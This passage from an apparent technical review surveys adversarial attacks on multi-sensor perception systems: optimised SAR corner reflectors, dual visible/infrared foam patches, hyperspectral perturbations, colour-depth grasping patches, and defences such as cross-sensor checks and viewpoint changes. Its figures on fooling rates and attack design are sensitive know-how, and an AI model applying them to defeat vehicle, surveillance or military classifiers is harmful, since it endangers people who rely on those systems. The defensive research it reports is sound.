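The table shows that the models depend mainly on the camera. It does not show which sensor is easier to attack, because the blur and the missing points are not equally severe. Automotive radar returns only a few scattered points, and the detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects before matching radar points to them. This filters out false radar points, but radar can then do little to restore an object that the camera missed.

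The damage to detection may be larger than the table shows. Under most kinds of heavy blur, precision stopped falling at about three-quarters of its normal level. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, so the remaining precision probably came from the car's other cameras. They also used blur and lens distortion, and did not optimise any perturbation against the models.

Optimised attacks can exploit the same imbalance. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that attacks are stronger when they concentrate the perturbation on the more fragile input. According to *MMCert* (2024), an earlier attack undermined a multi-sensor driving system by targeting only the camera.

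### Radar alongside optical images

Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes from many points along the satellite's path into a detailed image. An attacker can change that image with corner reflectors. These are metal plates joined at right angles, and they send a strong echo back towards the radar.

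Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated reflectors placed on and around military vehicles. They searched for reflector positions and angles that would mislead a known classifier from many directions. The fooling rate is the share of radar images the classifier got wrong because of the reflectors.

| Reflectors | Attacker's knowledge of the viewing angle | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
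| 4, placed at random | None | 7% |
| 3, optimised | None | 41% |
| 4, optimised | None | 69% |
| 8, optimised | None | 82% |
| 1, optimised | Within 45 degrees | 47% |
| 1, optimised | Exact | 99% |

The random reflectors covered the same range of directions as the four optimised ones, so most of the effect comes from the optimisation. The 99% result is less impressive than it looks, because the attack was tested on the same image it was designed for. Reflectors designed using one classifier fooled another, AlexNet, 77% of the time, but fooled some other networks less often.

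A radar classifier is therefore not safe by itself. Still, Lemeire and colleagues know of no complete test of the attack with a real radar in flight. Their simulation leaves out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. The attacker also has to know the radar's specifications, place each reflector precisely, and set the reflectors up again if the vehicle moves relative to its background.

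Using radar as a separate check makes attacks harder. A printed sheet has little effect on the radar echo, and reflectors added to change the echo are visible in optical images, where they could spoil a pattern designed without them. The attacker would have to design the sheet and reflectors together so that the optical and radar models both report the same false object. Radar images are also becoming easier to obtain. By June 2025, ICEYE was operating 48 radar satellites and Capella Space was operating 7, according to Lemeire and colleagues.

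### More bands in the same image

Extra spectral bands provide weaker redundancy. Hyperspectral cameras record dozens or hundreds of narrow bands, but neighbouring bands carry much of the same information, as *Anti-Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes. An attacker who can edit the file can also change every band at once.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* gives results for six networks designed to resist such attacks. The table shows three of them on two datasets, before any adversarial training. The attack was 50 steps of projected gradient descent with full knowledge of the network.

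| Network | Pavia: no attack, attack | Houston: no attack, attack |
|---|---|---|
| SSFCN | 96%, 14% | 97%, 13% |
| SpaFCN | 96%, 50% | 96%, 14% |
| S³ANet | 99%, 79% | 99%, 71% |

The networks received the same bands, so the large differences come from their designs and training. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack for all six networks, but only to 23% for SSFCN on Pavia. In a further test on images of Pavia University, misclassified samples from several classes were labeled "meadows". An untargeted attack might therefore be enough for an attacker who wanted a false "meadows" label.

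Attacks on hyperspectral classifiers also transfer, but only with a large enough perturbation. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) describes an attack that divides the image into blocks, both spatially and by band, and randomly transforms each block while searching for a perturbation. This discourages the perturbation from relying on the few bands that matter most to the surrogate model. On 48-band images of Houston, a single-step attack with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) reduced the accuracy of four other networks from about 99% to between 40% and 53%. With a budget of 0.01, their accuracy stayed between 80% and 89%.

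Extra bands may help more against paint, which the 13-band cloud detector tested by Du and colleagues largely resisted.

### One object that misleads two cameras

Drones often carry a visible-light camera and a thermal infrared camera. An ordinary printed pattern may look blank in infrared, but *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap coloured foam board that shows a pattern to both cameras. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so the board warms unevenly, which creates the infrared pattern.

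Researchers photographed boards of many colours with visible-light and infrared cameras, then trained a small network to predict each colour's infrared brightness. This let them search for a single set of patch colours that lowered a detector's scores in both kinds of image. In digital tests on drone images, the patch hid 57% to 70% of the vehicles that each of four detectors had found. A patch designed for visible light alone hid 22% to 33%, and random patches hid 2% to 11%.

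Long and colleagues also printed boards 1.2 metres wide, put them on car roofs and filmed them from drones. They report that the boards worked at distances of roughly 10 to 100 metres, but do not give a success rate for each distance. The infrared pattern depends on sunlight, so it should fade after dark, when a thermal camera is most useful.

Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, try to remove this dependence by combining materials that emit heat differently. At the same temperature, their polished aluminium emits 15% as much heat radiation as a perfect emitter, and their ceramic emits 90%. They argue that this contrast persists when the temperature changes, and report success in simulation.

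The simulation probably overstates the contrast because it leaves out reflected heat. A surface that emits little reflects most of the heat radiation from its surroundings. At 27 °C the ceramic emits about 344 watts per square metre more than the aluminium, but if the surroundings are at 17 °C, reflection cuts the difference to about 44. If the materials and their surroundings are at the same temperature, the difference disappears. A car roof facing a cold sky would keep more of the contrast than a patch facing warm buildings.

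An attack can also target the alignment between the images. Two cameras sit in different places and may record at slightly different times, so their images never line up perfectly. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, add a camouflaged patch and edit the infrared image to shift the vehicle in that image alone. This disrupts fusion models that expect the vehicle to be in the same place in both images. The shift requires access to the image files, unless the misalignment happens by chance.

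A single object can mislead more than two sensors. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes one designed to attack a car's camera, laser scanner and radar together. Using sensors that rely on different physics makes an attack harder, but it does not guarantee that they will fail independently.

### Voting across dates

Suppose a classifier labels five images of the same place on different dates and the system accepts the majority answer. If a pattern fools each image independently with probability p, the chance that it fools at least three is

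10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The most successful squares that Czaja and colleagues simulated made the classifier give the target label in 19% of images when designed using one view and 53% when designed using four. If errors were independent across five images, a majority vote would be wrong about 5% of the time at the 19% rate and about 56% of the time at the 53% rate, so voting would slightly help the attacker in the second case.

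Even the 5% figure is optimistic, because a pattern that stays in place makes errors correlated across images. Suppose the pattern works in 76% of images at a quarter of sites and never works at the others. The average is still 19%, but a majority vote is now wrong at about 23% of sites, compared with 19% for a single image.

Choosing dates from different seasons would make the errors less alike but delay the answer. Sentinel-2 passes every five days, but if cloud hides half of its images, collecting five clear ones takes about six weeks. After a forest is cleared, it would take about four weeks on average to get the three clear images needed to change the majority. That delay is acceptable for an annual land-cover map but too long for stopping illegal logging.

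Voting across dates gives less protection against someone who can edit the files, because they can compute a new perturbation for each date. Labeling each date separately is still safer than relying only on a change-detection model, in which altering one date can corrupt the labels for both.

### Colour and depth on a robot

A depth camera seems useful for detecting a flat sticker meant to fool a colour camera, because the sticker barely changes the distance to a surface. However, an attacker who controls the video can alter the colour and depth images together, and many grasping networks take both as one input. Xie and colleagues used such a joint attack for safety in their Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy (MAQP), published in March 2026. It extends QFAAP, which steers a robot away from objects near a person's hand, to networks that use depth as well as colour.

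Like QFAAP, MAQP covers the hand with a pattern in the robot's own copy of the images, but it uses one patch for colour and another for depth. The difficulty is that the network can react more strongly to depth, which would leave the colour patch with little influence in the short time available for fitting it to the hand. MAQP measures the imbalance as

ρ = ‖gradient for depth‖ / (‖gradient for colour‖ / 3)

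and multiplies the colour gradient by ρ. The 3 accounts for the three colour channels. MAQP also starts the two patches from different kinds of random values and allows larger changes to depth at greater distances, where depth cameras are noisier.

The table shows each adjustment's effect on a score for how well the patch raises grasp quality. Each pair gives the score without the adjustment, then with it.

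| Network | Different starting values | Balanced gradients | Larger depth changes at distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG-CNN2 | 96.3%, 94.9% | 90.6%, 93.1% | 87.5%, 90.3% |
| GR-ConvNet | 93.4%, 94.4% | 91.5%, 93.0% | 88.2%, 89.5% |
| FCG-Net | 89.6%, 92.4% | 88.4%, 85.3% | 89.2%, 85.9% |

Every adjustment made one network worse. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because GG-CNN2 was built for depth and FCG-Net for colour. But the final scores and running times in the last column match those of GR-ConvNet and FCG-Net in their main results with the two names swapped. If the names in the last column are wrong, the network that got worse was GR-ConvNet, which was built for both depth and colour, so the explanation would not hold.

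The balancing step may also do less than intended. QFAAP updates its patch using only the sign of each gradient entry. If MAQP does the same, multiplying the colour gradient by a positive number doesn't change the update, and the small differences in that column could be due to chance.

In robot trials, a hand moved towards the robot's chosen object, withdrew and approached again. The robot responded by turning away, returning and turning away again in 21 of 25 trials with the basic patches and 23 of 25 with patches fitted to the hand. The trials show that someone who controls both the colour and depth streams can steer the robot's choice, so depth inside the same network is not an independent check. They did not include a colour-only patch, so they do not show how much the depth patch added.

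Adding cameras has a similar weakness, because a wrist camera and an overhead camera can record the same patch. The attack in *One Patch, Many Policies* disrupted robots that used both cameras.

Touch and force sensing are more independent because a printed pattern cannot change an object's weight. If a robot mistakes a 1.2-kilogram bottle of detergent for a 300-gram cup, it expects to lift about 3 newtons and measures about 12. The check is easy to add to an arm that already has a force sensor, but it works only after contact. There seems to be little published evidence on how well such checks catch adversarial examples.

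### Moving the camera for a second look

A robot can also change its viewpoint, which may weaken a patch by making it look narrower or hiding it behind the object. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained a system called Rein-EAD to choose these movements. One network combines each new image with information from earlier ones, and another selects the next camera position. Training rewards movements that make the system's prediction more accurate and less uncertain.

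They first tested it on face recognition, using patches meant to make one person pass as another. The table covers the attack they designed to work from many angles.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Several views from random positions | 77% |
| A network trained to combine views | 31% |
| The same network with learned movement (EAD, an earlier version) | 11% |
| Rein-EAD | 7% |

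Random views cut the success rate of patches not designed for changes in viewpoint to between 4% and 8%. They failed against the stronger patch because the errors were correlated across views, as they would be for a fixed ground pattern photographed on several dates. Choosing the views and learning how to combine them helped much more than collecting more of them.

Object recognition is closer to what a robot arm does. Patches designed without taking the Rein-EAD defence into account succeeded at most 4% of the time. An adaptive attack succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 100% against the undefended classifier and 45% against the best other defence. That attack used an approximate gradient, so a better attack might succeed more often. Accuracy on unaltered objects stayed at about 89%.

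All these tests used computer-rendered scenes, where the camera could move freely. In the object tests, it could move up to 90 degrees to either side and directly overhead. A camera on a robot's wrist could make some of the same movements around a table but few in front of a deep shelf. The face recognition version could take up to 16 steps, which would add eight seconds if each movement took half a second.

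Changing the viewing angle helps satellites less. A flat pattern on the ground looks half as wide from 60 degrees off vertical, but only 13% narrower from 30 degrees, the limit Czaja and colleagues set for usable images. An operator who wants a more independent second image would usually do better with radar.

### What to do when measurements disagree

Most disagreements between sensors will come from ordinary model errors rather than attacks. Suppose an agency uses separate optical and radar models to check whether 10,000 fields contain the declared crop. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 1,800 fields. If ten farmers fool the optical model, the radar model will catch about nine of them, but an inspector would have to check roughly 200 flagged fields for each farmer caught.

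Misaligned images cause more false alarms. Radar looks sideways and shifts the tops of tall buildings towards the satellite, so a building can appear in different places in the two images. A field may also be harvested between the two passes. Comparing whole fields instead of single pixels and choosing images taken close together in time would reduce both problems.

When two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone also doesn't show which one is wrong. *A Survey on Safe Multi-Modal Learning System* (2024) describes a fusion method that checks for inconsistent inputs and counteracts the altered one. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability and switching to a safe fallback when one degrades badly. But if an attacker can make the unaltered sensor look unreliable, for example by blinding it, the system may rely on the altered one.

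When its sources disagree, a mapping system can mark the place as unresolved, request another image and send important cases to an analyst. It should leave such places out of automatic enforcement instead of averaging the conflicting answers. A robot can keep its distance, look again from another angle and put the item aside for a person if the conflict remains. Stopping is safer than guessing in most workplaces, but it makes the work easier for an attacker to halt, since misleading one sensor is enough.
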